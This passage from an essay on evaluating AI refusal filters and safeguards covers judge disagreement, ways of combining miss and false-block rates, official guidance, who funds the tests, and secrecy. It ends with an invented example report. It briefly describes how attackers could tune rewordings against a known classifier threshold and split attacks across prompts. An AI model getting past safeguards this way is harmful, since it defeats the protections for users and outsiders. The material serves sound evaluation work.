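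MLCommons treats any change to the model, filter, instructions or settings as a new system, so the old grade no longer applies. Companies that update their products every few weeks would have to retest constantly, so a short repeat test after minor changes would be a reasonable compromise.

### When the judges disagree

Evaluators usually use another language model as a judge to classify whether an answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, and the rate of harmful answers for Llama-3.1-8B was ten times as high with one as with the other. The judges' labels differed mostly on answers that helped a little, or that gave a warning and then helped anyway.

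The lower of the two rates came from a judge in the same family as the tested model. A judge trained by the same company may share the tested model's standard for what is acceptable, so Al Hasan and Biswas chose judges from two families. One case isn't enough to show favouritism. One of the two researchers also reviewed 50 cases described as disagreements and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those numbers can't be right as described, because the reviewer could have agreed with only one judge in each disagreement, and the two counts add up to 88 rather than 50 or fewer.

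A judge's mistakes matter more when harmful answers are rare. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to have a 1% miss rate, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would look almost the same. Evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a random sample of answers, including some the judge labeled safe. They should also name the exact judge model. RefusalBench replaced two of its three judges when they became unavailable, and Applied Scientific Intelligence warns readers to be careful when comparing Claude Opus 4.8, which the new panel scored, with earlier models.

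### Combining the errors

Buyers want a ranking, and any ranking needs some way to combine the two errors.

| Method | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Full curve | Which threshold the operator uses |
| Miss rate at a fixed false-block rate | Whether the fixed rate is a sensible limit |
| One weighted score | The value judgement in the weight, and which error lowered the score |
| Results for a range of cost ratios | Differences between one miss and another |

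A full curve contains the most information, but evaluators often reduce it to the area under the curve, which averages over thresholds that nobody would use. They also can't draw one for a chat model's trained refusals, which have no adjustable threshold. A miss rate at a fixed false-block rate is easier to compare and suits a developer with a firm limit on false blocks. But confirming a false-block rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples, even if the filter blocks none of them.

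Weighted scores are the easiest to misuse. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, reports both error rates and also combines them in an F1 score,

F1 = 2C / (2C + B + M),

where C is the number of harmful items caught, B the number of false blocks and M the number of misses. Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful items and blocks 5% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 0.92. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the same filter scores 0.03. The score therefore describes the test's mixture of items as much as the filter.

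Youden's J avoids this problem because it uses rates, but it also weights the two errors, counting one percentage point of misses the same as one percentage point of false blocks. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, one miss therefore counts as much as 999 false blocks. Virus Bulletin's spam score instead gives the false-positive rate a weight of five.

Using a range of cost ratios shows how much the ranking depends on this choice. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, Unit 42's figures give the following result:

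- Platform 1 is best if a miss is worth fewer than about 13 false blocks.
- Platform 2 is best between about 13 and 7,700.
- Platform 3 is best above about 7,700.

Most buyers would choose Platform 2 even if they disagreed on the exact weight. The upper boundary is very uncertain because Platform 3 caught only two more attacks than Platform 2.

Neither the developer nor the buyer should set the weights alone. A buyer suffers from false blocks but, like the developer, may escape most of the harm from misses. When a miss could seriously injure outsiders, a regulator or another public body is better placed to set a minimum weight for misses. When the harm falls mainly on buyers, they can reasonably choose their own weights, as SE Labs already invites readers of its antivirus tests to do.

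### Official guidance

Public guidance concentrates on misses. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must prevent, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the first four steps are enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence. The institute's summary doesn't mention false blocks, but a developer could easily add a limit on them to the first step.

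*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies these principles to an imaginary AI assistant. Testers try to get harmful answers from it, and their results are used to draw curves showing how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. These curves are more informative than a single miss rate because they distinguish a filter that delays an attacker for weeks from one that fails in an hour. The testers attack "proxy safeguards", which are similar to the ones the developer will release. If the released version is looser, reporting its false-block rate alongside the proxy's test results would overstate its protection, so both measurements should come from the same version.

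Other guidance deals with testing in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft meant to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices in July but left out safeguard testing, including tests of refusals. MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark also concerns misses, since it measures how much a system's safety grade falls under attack.

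The UK institute did help pay for work that directly addresses the tradeoff. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes a way for AI companies to write adjustable cybersecurity refusal rules that weigh the value to defenders against the help to attackers. The method judges one prompt at a time, so it may miss attacks split across prompts, like those testers used against Fable 5.1.

### Who pays for the test

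A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to keep them happy. It might please them without falsifying anything, by testing with old attacks or by letting the vendor decide whether to publish the results.

Selective publication can make a filter look much better than it is when tests are small. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 10%, and five laboratories each test it on 50 harmful cases. There is about a 45% chance that at least one will report a miss rate of 4% or less. If one does, the vendor can publish that report, which is accurate about its own test, and keep the other four private.

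Evaluators may also have an interest in the results. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if the platforms' built-in filters look weak. Five employees of Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote RefusalBench, and they describe running into refusals in their own routine work. That doesn't make their results wrong, and they left themselves less room to choose a convenient result by fixing their prompts and main statistical tests before running the models.

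MLCommons let employees of AI companies help design AILuminate and offered its sponsors a place in the first public results. To limit their influence, it bought prompts from several outside suppliers, kept the official prompts secret and scored the answers with a private evaluator. A company gets only its final grades. This secrecy makes cheating harder but prevents outsiders from checking individual decisions, so a second organisation should audit a sample of them.

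A vendor can still pay for a fair test if the contract fixes the fee and the method in advance and requires publication whatever the result. The report should name the sponsor and state how many other tests the vendor commissioned.

### What to keep secret

Publishing everything would help attackers. Someone who had a copy of the classifier and knew its exact threshold could reword a request on their own computer until it scored just below that threshold, and then send only the final version. Without the copy and the threshold, they would have to experiment on the live service, where repeated blocks may attract attention. Miss rates for each type of attack are also sensitive, because attackers could use them to decide where to start.

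To compare products, customers need the error rates a threshold produces, not the threshold itself. Publishing false-block rates for particular subjects gives an attacker little help. The developer can give the threshold and the detailed miss rates to an independent evaluator, who confirms that the tested setting is the one in use. UK AISI similarly suggests that developers share their full reasoning with relevant outsiders and publish a redacted version.

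Evaluators can protect their test cases in the same way. Weidener and colleagues kept their 15 openly harmful prompts private but published a digital fingerprint of each. A researcher who gets permission to see a prompt can check that nobody has changed it since the test.

### A model report

The table below shows results for an imaginary filter that checks a coding agent's actions. **All the numbers are invented.** Brackets show 95% ranges. The first range allows for several false blocks in the same session. Treating every action as independent would give a misleadingly narrow range of 0.18–0.32%. The per-session formula would have predicted interruptions in 11% of sessions, but the evaluator counted them in 7.8%.

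| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Filter 2.1, with the model, instructions and settings that customers use, October 2026 |
| False blocks in ordinary work | 48 of 20,000 harmless actions: 0.24% (0.14–0.34%) |
| Harmless sessions interrupted | 31 of 400, with 50 actions each: 7.8% (5.5–10.8%) |
| False blocks in borderline work | 66 of 600 harmless actions: 11.0% (8.7–13.8%) |
| Misses, on tasks matched to the borderline work | 36 of 400 harmful actions: 9.0% (6.6–12.2%) |
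| Misses according to a second judge, who also counted partial harm | 52 of 400: 13.0% (10.1–16.7%) |
| All blocks in live use | 0.33% of actions; reviewers found that 363 of 500 sampled blocks were false |
| What happened after a false block | The agent finished the task another way in 39 of 48 cases |
| A stricter threshold on the same test | 1.0% false blocks in ordinary work, 4.0% misses |
| A looser threshold on the same test | 0.05% false blocks in ordinary work, 21.0% misses |
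| When the chosen threshold is the best of the three | If a miss is worth about 16 to 152 false blocks and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful |
| Evaluator and funding | An outside laboratory; the developer paid a fixed fee and agreed to publish any result |
| Other tests the developer commissioned | One, also published |
| Information kept private | The exact threshold and the harmful test cases; the laboratory has both |
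| Next test | After any change to the model, filter or instructions, using new harmful cases |
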